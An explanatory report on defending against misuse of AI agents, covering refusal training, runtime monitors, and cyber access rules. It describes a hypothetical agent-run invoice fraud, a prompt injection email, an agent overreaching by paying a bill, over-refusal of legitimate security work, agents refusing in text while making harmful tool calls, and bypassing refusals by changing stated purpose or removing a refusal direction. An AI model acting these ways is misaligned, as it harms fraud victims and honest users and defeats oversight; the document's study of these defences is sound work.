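# Runtime Monitoring and Refusal Training as Defences Against the Misuse of AI Agents

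## Agentic misuse and the two defences against it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email, a web browser or a company's accounts software, to work through a task over many steps. Agentic misuse occurs when a person directs an agent to carry out harmful or unauthorised actions, such as defrauding a business or breaking into a computer system. Developers rely mainly on two defences, refusal training and runtime monitoring. Refusal training changes the model so that it declines harmful requests. A runtime monitor is separate from the model's own decision to refuse. It reads the agent's inputs, actions or internal activity during use, and can raise an alarm or block the next step.

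People already attempt this kind of misuse. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a network of fake dating apps meant to defraud the people who joined. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they are a poor guide to how common misuse is.

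### How an agent acts

The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that the word "agent" has no settled definition. How an agent works is easier to describe, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, does so for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools into a prompt. The model responds either with a message to the user, which ends the turn, or with a tool call, which is a structured command to run some code, send an email or query a database. The harness executes the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can set off hundreds of these rounds. The trajectory is the ordered record of all the requests, messages, tool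 calls and results in a run.

The model only produces text. The harness carries out the commands in that text, such as sending an email. A monitor can block an action only because it can inspect the model's command before the harness executes it.

An agent's trajectory also soon includes steps that the user didn't specify. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that handles receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each receipt, sorts the expenses and submits them, but the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap. The agent now needs the expense policy, which the user never mentioned, and nobody could have predicted this step from the original request.

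A chatbot's harm lies in the text it produces, but an agent can also cause harm through the actions its text triggers, and its final message may give no sign of this. Bolin notes that even in harmless work, an agent can end its turn with a short message that a file is ready, when the real product is the code on the user's machine. Some of these effects are hard to undo. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) lists money transfers, emails and file changes, any of which may happen before the user notices. Safety tests now cover actions too. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) built *AgentHarm*, an early benchmark of malicious tasks for agents. In its current tests, reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI judges its flagship model's actions as well as its final response.

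### An invoice fraud, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a man uses an office agent that can open files, write documents, and send and answer email. He uploads a list of forty small firms and their suppliers. He tells the agent to email each firm posing as its supplier, say that the supplier has changed banks, attach an invoice payable to his own account, and answer any questions. A chatbot could draft a letter for him, but the agent can also prepare all forty invoices, send them, and reassure a doubtful bookkeeper the next morning.

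The first defence against the man is the model's refusal training. A model with this training should decline a request this blunt before it makes any tool calls. It can also decline later, for instance when it opens the list and sees what the letters are for. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports tests of both cases on an early agent that used a web browser. Testers placed the harmful prompt either at the start or in the middle of a conversation, and the model refused 97% of the tasks. But the man could instead write that his company has changed banks and wants its customers to know. An honest supplier's office would send exactly the same request, so a model that refused it would be useless to that office.

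A monitor that checks the request works from the same text as the agent's model, so no update will let it detect fraud in a request that contains no evidence of it. But its owner can change it quickly without retraining that model. During one round of testing for Operator, OpenAI raised the share of attacks that a monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day, though that monitor looked for planted instructions rather than dishonest users.

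The first tool call that sends an email contains more evidence: a letterhead, a sender's address and an account number. A monitor can compare these and block the call before the harness executes it, but a single letter about new bank details still looks much like ordinary business post. By the fifth letter, a monitor that reads the whole trajectory can easily see the pattern, because the letters give the same bank account for five unrelated suppliers, but four letters have already gone out. Waiting for better evidence therefore means more victims. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) accounts for this in its scoring by crediting only alarms inside the "harm window", which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the execution of the harmful goal.

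According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a monitor flags suspected spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the model's prompt to steer its answer. Anthropic stops the response altogether only in a narrow set of cases.

Suppose the man opens a fresh conversation for each firm. Each trajectory then contains at most one letter, and only the account links them. To find such patterns, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. It can warn the user or close the account, and its threat intelligence team bans the accounts behind the operations it investigates. Suspension cannot return money that a firm has already paid. As a measure short of suspension, OpenAI (2025), in an addendum on a later version of Operator, lists rate limits to deter abuse at scale. Evidence about an account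 can also affect what the model refuses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk, in which the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests. For high-risk users, the monitors also take in more context.

### Misuse, prompt injection and overreach

An office agent can also send money to the wrong account when its user is honest. Suppose a bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the month's bills, and one bill contains a hidden instruction to pay somebody else. In this attack, called prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing an instruction to forward the last ten messages in the inbox to a stranger.

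Or suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to "handle" an overdue bill, meaning to look into it, and the agent pays it. This is overreach, because the agent exceeded its task even though nobody had planted anything to make it do so. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* describes nearly the same case, where the right action was to show the user the pending requests and ask what to do.

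Which defences can work depends on whether the user intends the harm. OpenAI had Operator ask for confirmation before steps such as a purchase or an email, and estimated that the risk from the model's mistakes fell by about 90%, mainly because of these confirmations. They don't stop the invoice fraudster, who will click "yes" all forty times. Consistent with this, OpenAI's addendum lists confirmations under prompt injection and mistakes, while under harmful tasks from users it lists refusal training, human and automated review for fraud, and the rate limits. OpenAI's newer safeguards follow the same logic, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra names misuse and misalignment as separate causes of harmful cyber actions. When the monitor for misaligned actions pauses a task, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the agent continues. This is a sensible response when the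 agent has overreached, but it doesn't help when the user is the one misusing the agent.

It can be hard to tell from outside which of these has happened. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) relays a report by Axios that leading US banks have found unapproved agents operating in customers' accounts, some acting independently of their instructions. A senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell an agent with the customer's authority from one that has gone rogue. Researchers also use terms differently. Pramod and colleagues use "misuse" for both prompt injection and decomposition, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless, but only their decomposition results concern dishonest users.

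### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose the office agent's provider runs a monitor over 10,000 trajectories, and that 100 of them are frauds. These counts are invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 90 out of 189, or about 48%. More than half of the monitor's alarms therefore fall on honest users, despite its high recall and low false-positive rate.

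Precision depends on how common fraud is, while the other two measures need not. If only 10 of the 10,000 trajectories were frauds, the same monitor would catch nine of them and flag about 100 honest ones, for a precision of roughly 8%. This is one reason researchers often fix the false-positive rate at a level a provider can tolerate and then compare monitors by recall. Pramod and colleagues keep the rate below 10%, which is reasonable for ranking monitors, but that limit would allow nearly 990 false alarms on the traffic in the table.

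OpenAI's monitor for Operator caught 76 of 77 prompt injection attempts, a recall of 99%, and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens in normal use, or about 0.3%. OpenAI also reports a precision of 90%, which must come from a different mix of harmful and harmless screens, because combining these two sets would give 76 correct flags and 46 false ones, a precision of 62%. The 77 attempts came from OpenAI's own testing sessions, so the recall measures performance on attacks much like those the team had already seen.

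### What each defence has to show

Refusals produce both kinds of error as well. A model can carry out a fraud, or it can turn away the honest supplier, which is over-refusal. OpenAI tuned the early Operator to be especially cautious, and on a standard test it avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time, against 90% for GPT-4o, the chat model of the day. Reducing over-refusal need not let more misuse through. Four months later, OpenAI reported that a version of Operator built on a newer model refused every request in its tests of illicit and prohibited financial activities, while over-refusals on agent tasks fell from 30% to 13%. Monitors still disrupt honest users' work too. OpenAI warns that its checks on Astra may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

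Anyone building or judging these defences needs to know how much harm each one prevents, how much legitimate work it blocks, and how much computing and staff time it uses. They also need to know whether the two fail on the same cases, which testing each one separately doesn't show. Suppose refusal training stops 90 of 100 frauds, and the monitor, tested alone on the same 100, flags 90. If the monitor misses the same ten frauds that the model carries out, adding it prevents nothing. If it misses ten others, no fraud gets through, and if the failures are unrelated, about one does. Jailbreaks are inputs designed to make a model do what it was trained to refuse. OpenAI's tests of Astra against them leave out the classifiers that surround the model in production, so, as OpenAI acknowledges, they measure only one layer of defence.

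The invoice fraud gives some reason to expect that the two defences will miss some of the same attacks, since a monitor that reads only the request has no more evidence than the model that a polite notice about new bank details is fraudulent. A monitor is more likely to catch what the model misses when it can read data the model doesn't have, such as the same account number appearing in forty separate conversations.

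## Drawing the line between misuse and legitimate work

Before a developer can train a model to refuse misuse or build a monitor to catch it, someone has to write a rule for what counts as misuse. The people who label training examples need that rule, and so do the people who score the results, because they can't calculate recall or false-positive rates until each case has a label. The rule is hardest to write for dual-use requests, which are common in cybersecurity and serve honest and dishonest users equally well.

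Suppose a security engineer at a hospital has just patched a published flaw in the hospital's booking website. She asks an agent to write a working attack on the flaw and run it against a test copy of the site, to check that the patch works. Companies also hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. An intruder who wanted to know whether the hospital was still vulnerable would need the same attack and could ask for it in the same words.

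### Permission that the agent can't see

The engineer has the hospital's permission and the intruder doesn't, but the evidence for that is in a contract or a job description, not in the conversation. Either of them can tell the agent that they have permission. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to test a login page. The agent refused because it couldn't verify the claim. Refusing would be right if the user were an impostor, but it would wrongly turn away a real security engineer.

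Jones and colleagues propose that the agent examine the target before it decides, by fetching the page, checking the site's certificate and working out what kind of system it is. The agent would always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, and always agree to attack obvious practice targets. Under this rule the hospital's engineer could test her copy of the site but never the live one, even with written permission. For all other targets, the decision would depend on context. The rule therefore gives little help with most security work, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge falls into this group.

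Their tests suggest that models were judging targets by appearances. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task when the researchers served harmless dummy pages under the addresses of real websites, but refused none when they planted flaws in pages from real websites in the four protected fields. The researchers wanted agents to inspect the target, recognise what it was and then refuse, but across eight models this happened in only 18 of 800 runs. These rates are out of date, since Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models. However, inspecting a hospital's website would still not tell an agent whether the hospital had hired the person giving the orders.

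### Rating the request instead of the user

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose that developers judge a request by its technical content and ignore what the user says about it. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a shorter account from Irregular, the AI security company where most of them work, supports this with two prompts that asked for identical actions and differed only in the user's stated purpose. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other, which means a user can get around the refusal by stating a different purpose.

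In the framework, experts rate each request as low, moderate or high on five elements. The table shows ratings for two requests. Irregular's experts rated the one from the comparison above, which involved extracting credentials from a cloud system and deleting its audit logs. The ratings for the hospital engineer's request are invented.

| Element | What the expert judges | Testing the patch | Taking credentials and deleting logs |
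|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Moderate | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user were an attacker | Moderate | Moderate |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the response would show | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the response would improve the user's security | High | Limited |
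| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Moderate | Low |

A developer then needs a policy that turns the ratings into a decision. Irregular's example of a strict policy is a decision tree that allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The engineer's request fails despite its high defensive benefit, because a working attack on a booking site could do real damage if misused.

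Irregular also sketches a more complex tree that uses all five elements. In one invented version, looser than the strict policy, the model refuses if the offensive risk is high and helps if it is low. If the risk is moderate, the decision depends on the defensive benefit. If the benefit is high, the model helps unless the request rates high on contribution or complexity. If the benefit is moderate, the model helps only if honest users often ask for the same thing, and if it is low, the model refuses.

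The engineer now gets her test. The request to take credentials and delete logs still fails, because it combines moderate risk with little benefit to a defender. But a developer who adopts the looser tree has to accept that an intruder who copied the engineer's wording would get help too.

Irregular presents its trees as illustrations, not recommendations, and warns that the strict one would block many useful requests. It describes the framework as a synthesis of expert judgement, not an objective measurement. Experts currently assign the ratings by hand, so a working system would need a classifier trained on their labels. The framework considers each prompt in isolation, which leaves it vulnerable to decomposition, where a harmful task is split across several prompts. It would also do little against the invoice fraud, where the content of the request is harmless.

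Stated intent probably shouldn't be ignored altogether. Claims of good intentions are weak evidence because liars can easily make them, but few people falsely say they are planning a crime. A rule can therefore disregard claims of good intentions and still count stated malicious intent against a request. Anthropic prohibits requests with stated malicious intent even from security professionals it has vetted.

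### What a strict line costs

Anthropic published its own line for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. In a post on the model's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts security work into four categories, which it trains classifiers outside the model to tell apart:

- Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, offers far more to attackers than to defenders. The classifiers should block all of it.
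- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing and writing exploits, which are working attacks on particular flaws. Anthropic expects to block this too until it can better restrict it to people it trusts.
- Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic would like to allow most of it but still blocks a large share.
- Benign use includes secure coding, log analysis and incident response. The classifiers should let it through.

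The hospital engineer's request involves an exploit, so the classifiers should block it whatever permission she has. The line also depends partly on competitors' models, because Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. A search that Anthropic blocks today could become acceptable once those models can find the same vulnerabilities.

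Anthropic calls the acceptable work that it blocks out of caution the "safety margin". A wider margin blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Results on FrontierBench v0.1 give one measure of how often safety classifiers interrupt legitimate work. The benchmark has 74 hard computing tasks and emphasises science and engineering, such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results for both Fable 5 and Opus 5, a later model with a narrower set of blocks. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 42% of the calls to the model, in 26% of the trials. For Opus 5, the figures were 5% and 4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol triggered no safety classifiers. Flagged calls went to an older model, Opus 4.8, which scores only 18.7% on the benchmark by itself, so Fable 5's score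 of 33.7% may understate its ability.

The 26% of trials that contained 42% of all calls must have been at least 1.6 times as long as the average trial. A long task gives a classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. Each call also normally includes the earlier steps, so one suspicious passage may trigger the classifier repeatedly.

A strict line on cybersecurity doesn't account for all of the 42%. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the classifiers also screen for requests about biology and chemistry and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and FrontierBench includes computational biology. Help Net Security also reports Anthropic's figure that the safeguards activate in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but an average over all users can hide a much higher rate among people who do technical work. *Claude’s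 Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused or rerouted some of their prompts. On ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled version, the rerouting rate was 100%.

Tests of the model alone also don't measure how often safeguards block legitimate work. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless single questions in Anthropic's own test, but that test left out the classifiers.

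Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions for Opus 5 than for Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek. The share of FrontierBench trials with a flag fell by about the same proportion. The main rule change lets anyone use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, while the classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that attackers often lack the source code, whereas the people who maintain a program have it. Access to source code thus serves as a proxy for permission, which the classifiers can't detect directly. The proxy is imperfect, since anyone can download open-source code, and some defenders have to examine programs whose source they don't have.

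Anthropic reports that Opus 5's classifiers catch nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's. If that holds outside Anthropic's own test examples, much of the extra blocking on Fable 5 added little safety.

Refusals harm security staff most during an attack. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers that avoided the practical details as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for hardening systems against attack and 34.3% for analysing malware, but zero for reading logs. The models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

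The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students claimed permission, with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of those without such a claim. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate these claims with jailbreaks. But judging by the percentages, only about 140 requests contained a claim, and students may have mentioned their permission mainly when they were asking for something sensitive.

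The researchers removed the claim of authorisation from the refused requests and tried them again, to separate its effect from that of the task. The refusal rate for the group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, though some of that drop could come from asking twice, since a model's answers vary. The study is therefore good evidence that claiming authorisation didn't help defenders avoid refusals, but weaker evidence that it made refusals more likely.

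The study tested chatbots that are now two years old, and only on single questions. Campbell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for agents, because a person can reword a refused question, while an agent working alone may fail without anyone noticing. They also point out that attackers can avoid it by choosing models without safety training.

Complaints about Fable 5 began within days of its release. According to The Context (2026), users of the programmers' forum Hacker News were arguing by 11 June over whether the model displayed a notice when it handed a request to a weaker one. Some had seen a clear notice, but the model's documentation described certain safeguards around machine-learning research as deliberately invisible. Osmani, a software developer, accepted the classifiers' purpose but objected that they caught too many harmless queries near the sensitive subjects, including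 his request for a statistics calculator for clinical-trial data.

Anthropic conceded at the launch that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and said it aimed to reduce false positives. Opus 5's looser rule followed in July.

### Access for vetted users

A developer doesn't have to draw one line for everybody. It can check who some of its users are and block less of their work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) does this for security professionals, and since October it has had three tiers:

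| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

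According to The Context, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme follows the same template, requiring users to verify their identity before they can use stronger capabilities.

Individuals who apply to Anthropic for Defense Access need government-issued photo identification and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their registration details. Both describe their security work. Organisations also attest to measures that make their accounts harder to steal, such as replacing access keys every seven days.

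Red Team Access requires evidence of professional standing. A penetration-testing firm can offer an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A hospital's own testing team would have to document the hospital's security programme and show that its members hold recognised certificates or have a record of such work. Applicants for Specialized Access must show they have authority to test critical systems and explain what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

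Most of these checks establish who the applicant is, not whether a system's owner has agreed to a particular test. An in-house team seeking Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But that is a promise about future tests, and an approved tester could still point the agent at somebody else's network. Anthropic therefore bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and requires members to let it retain their data to look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for certain models can keep it, which leaves a gap in the monitoring.

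The hospital's engineer would probably start with Defense Access, which covers checking whether vulnerabilities are real. But she wants the agent to check a vulnerability by writing an exploit, and exploit development belongs to the Red Team tier, so somebody still has to decide which tier covers her request.

The evidence can be quick to check. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter for security practitioners, describes a case from before the programme had tiers, in which Anthropic approved a researcher three hours after the safeguards blocked them. AppSec Santa guesses that Anthropic looks for public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published findings or conference talks, which would favour people who already have a reputation. Individuals can't apply for Red Team Access, so a freelance penetration tester who hasn't set up a company is ineligible, however skilled. A small firm without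 an accreditation or comparable proof must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers.

Anthropic also restricts access for reasons unrelated to skill. It considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to share its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Security companies can apply to use the model on behalf of clients, but they can't yet sell a product that lets customers give the model their own instructions.

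Two days is also a long time for a hospital dealing with a break-in. If it hasn't applied beforehand, it has to rely on the rule for ordinary users, which can be stricter in practice than on paper. Anthropic's post on Fable 5 lists taking malware apart to see how it works as a benign use, which the classifiers aren't meant to block. But its page on the verification programme warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis by unapproved users.

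## Training a model to refuse harmful tool use

Once a developer has decided what counts as misuse, it can train the model to refuse it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model usually refuses requests for misuse. Most of the methods were developed for chatbots, where declining in words was enough to prevent the harm. An agent also has to avoid making the harmful tool call, and several studies from 2026 found that agents often make the call even when they refuse in words.

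### Learning from examples and preferences

The simplest method is to train the model on examples of refusals. A developer collects harmful requests, perhaps including a blunt version of the invoice fraud, and pairs each one with a suitable refusal. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one. The training program checks what probability the model gave to each token of the sample refusal and adjusts the weights to raise it. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the sum of −log p over those tokens, where p is the probability of each. A token with a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the loss and one with a probability of 90% adds only 0.1, so the largest corrections come where the model was least likely to refuse.

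The developer also has to include legitimate requests paired with helpful answers, because otherwise the model could reduce its loss by refusing everything. Even then, if most of the examples about exploits end in refusals, the model may learn a crude rule, such as refusing any request containing the word "exploit". This would be consistent with Campbell and colleagues' finding that student defenders were refused more often when their requests contained such words.

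In preference training, the model writes two answers to the same request, and a person, or another model that follows written guidelines, picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a separate reward model that scores answers. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores give 50% and a two-point lead gives 88%. During reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the model can learn to write answers that score well without being good.

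The effect of refusal training on an agent depends heavily on what the reward model is given to score. If it is given only the final message, an agent that sends fraudulent emails to forty firms and then says it can't help with fraud could receive as high a reward as one that sent nothing. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) point out in *Before Retrieval Begins* that refusal training mainly supervises the text of the reply.

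### Learning the policy itself

Examples and preferences leave the model to work out the rule from individual cases. In 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which also teaches a reasoning model the content of the written policy. It has four steps:

1. The developer puts the safety policy in the prompt beside a request, and the model reasons about which clauses apply before it answers.
2. A grader model with its own copy of the policy discards the runs that reason badly or reach the wrong decision.
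3. The developer removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining reasoning and answers. To reproduce them, the model has to recall the policy without seeing it.
4. In reinforcement learning, a grader with the policy scores the model's answers to further requests.

A model with this training might respond to the blunt invoice fraud by recalling a clause against impersonating businesses for money and noting that the user wants to pose as forty of them. The training should have an advantage on unfamiliar requests, because a clause can cover cases that nobody wrote an example for. An agent can also reason again before each tool call, when it may have opened the list of firms and seen more of the plan. But no clause will help if the request contains no sign of fraud, as with the polite notice about new bank details.

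### Grading the output

Teaching a model to choose between answering and refusing suits dual-use requests badly. Safe completions, a method that OpenAI adopted with GPT-5 in 2025, reward the model for being as useful as it can within the policy. A grader gives each output one score for safety and another for helpfulness, and the reward can be their product. These invented scores are for the hospital engineer who wants to test her patch:

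| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A working exploit | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| A bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Instructions for confirming that the patch is installed | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Because the two scores are multiplied, an output that does badly on either one gets a low overall score. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes behaviour of this kind, though it may have come from different training. In one test, the model wrote the voter-registration message the user asked for, but changed a line implying that it might already be too late to register.

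Partial help is harder to judge when the model is an agent. If the office agent prepares all forty invoices and refuses only to send them, its last message will look responsible, but the man has the files and can email them himself. The grader therefore has to examine the files and the tool calls as well as the message.

### What AgentHarm measures

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures whether models still refuse harmful requests when they have tools. It has 110 basic tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and variants bring the total to 440. The tasks are all openly malicious, which avoids the dual-use problem, and each requires between two and eight tools. The tools are imitations that return prepared results, so researchers can run the tasks without hurting anyone.

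One task tells the agent to find someone on the dark web who makes fake passports and order one. The agent has to run a search, open a page and email the forger. A short program then checks whether the agent used all three tools, used them in the right order, wrote to the right address and asked for a passport in the right name. Only the last check uses a language model. An agent that gets only the address wrong still earns partial credit.

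A second language model checks all of the agent's messages for refusals, since some agents refuse only after making several tool calls. The refusal rate alone would exaggerate the danger of some jailbreaks, which stop the model from refusing but impair it too much to complete the task. The harm score alone is ambiguous because an agent can score low either by refusing or by lacking the skill. To distinguish these cases, the researchers wrote a harmless counterpart to each task, such as emailing a consulate about a lost passport. An agent that completes the harmless version but not the harmful one is probably refusing rather than incapable.

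Andriushchenko and colleagues found that leading models at the time carried out many of the malicious tasks without any jailbreak. They suggested that safety training might not fully transfer from chat to agents. Testing this properly requires giving a model the same request with and without tools.

### The same request with and without tools

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, did this with *AgentHarm* tasks and eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In the chat condition the model had no tools. In another, it could see the tools for the task but had instructions to reply in ordinary prose. In the last, it had the tools and an instruction to act. The table gives the refusal rates for four of the eight models:

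| Model | Chat | Tools visible, reply in prose | Tools visible, told to act |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

All eight models refused less often when told to act, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. A prompt that encouraged tool use without providing any tools made little difference. Showing the models the tools while still asking for prose accounted for 23% to 62% of the drop. Chat results also poorly predicted which models would keep refusing when told to act. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B were less than a point apart in chat but 68 points apart when told to act.

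Some of the gap may come from measuring compliance differently in the two settings. In chat, a guard model (a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe) judged the replies. With tools, the researchers looked for calls to the tools that each task requires. The passport task begins with a search, so a model might have counted as complying before it reached the email.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, inspected the contents of the calls instead. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, with three versions of each request: chat, tools, and tools with jailbreak-style pressure. A program flagged any call that broke one of 20 rules, such as a call whose approval field read "skip_approval". The rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs with tools, so false alarms can't explain much of the result.

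The researchers took only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe call when the model had tools. Across five open-weight models, the share of refused requests that did so ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, then made unsafe calls on about 150 of those. Jailbreak-style pressure raised its share to 66%, but most of the gap between its behaviour in chat and with tools was present without that pressure.

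Command R's 10% is low partly because the model made few tool calls of any kind. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on just 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

Compared with neutral instructions, safety reminders in the system prompt cut the share of unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. However, Gupta and colleagues' prompts for the tool versions also mentioned specific tools, so either the wording or the tools themselves could have contributed to the gap.

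### Refusing and calling in the same turn

A model can also refuse in writing while making the harmful tool call. Nawal and colleagues gave seven small open-weight models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page and a tool that could fetch it. Individual models called the tool on 8% to 90% of the requests. In 33.6% of these harmful calls, the same turn contained a written refusal. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira had already reported this pattern in leading models. The harness executes a tool call regardless of the accompanying text, so anyone who read only the text would wrongly count these turns as refusals.

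The harm a model does by calling a tool while refusing in text depends on the tool. Here the call only fetched a page, which hurts nobody if the model then declines to help. If the tool sent money, the same turn would complete the theft despite the refusal. Nawal and colleagues didn't test tools of that kind, so the 33.6% is evidence that a model can refuse in text and still make the call, not an estimate of how often agents do damage while refusing.

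Refusing to call the tool didn't guarantee safety either, because a model could answer from what it already knew. The total rate of harm is the sum of two parts:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm after a call) + P(no call) × P(harm without a call)

Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8% of the harmful requests, and all of those runs ended in a harmful answer. When it didn't call the tool, it still answered harmfully 64.5% of the time. Its overall rate of harmful answers was therefore about 67% (0.078 × 1.00 + 0.922 × 0.645). A test that counted only tool calls would have ranked it the safest of the seven models, but its overall rate was the third worst.

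The models' tool calls depended partly on what the user wanted done. Nawal and colleagues rewrote 147 of the requests to make one part neutral at a time. Changing the requested action, such as producing a drug, altered the rate of tool calls by 19 points on average, while changing the topic altered it by 8. Six of the seven models also fetched the page for almost every request that concerned the same topic but had a protective or educational purpose. These results suggest that the models were not simply reacting to alarming topics, although the rewriting sometimes made requests less natural as well as less harmful.

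### Looking for the refusal inside the model

A model can refuse a harmful request in chat and then make the tool call that carries it out. One possible reason is that tools weaken the signal inside the model that leads it to refuse. To measure this signal, researchers use the long list of numbers with which each layer of the model's network represents the text so far. They average these lists over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, and a new prompt's position along it is a single number. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing a direction like this could stop a chat model from refusing.

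Gupta and colleagues found that the signal fell in four of their five models when tools were available. The signal also tended to be weaker in runs with unsafe calls. In a randomly chosen pair of one unsafe and one safe run, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

To test whether the weaker signal fully explained the missing refusals, the researchers reset it to its level in chat. This prevented between 13% and 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma 3 27B. Most of the improvement came from runs in which the model no longer made any call. At least 80% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe.

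Strengthening the signal further had a larger effect. For Qwen3-14B, the strongest setting that left its output coherent cut unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but it also reduced tool use on harmless requests from 66% to 48%. The direction seems to affect whether the model acts more than whether its actions are safe, which makes it a poor means of control even if it is useful as a warning sign.

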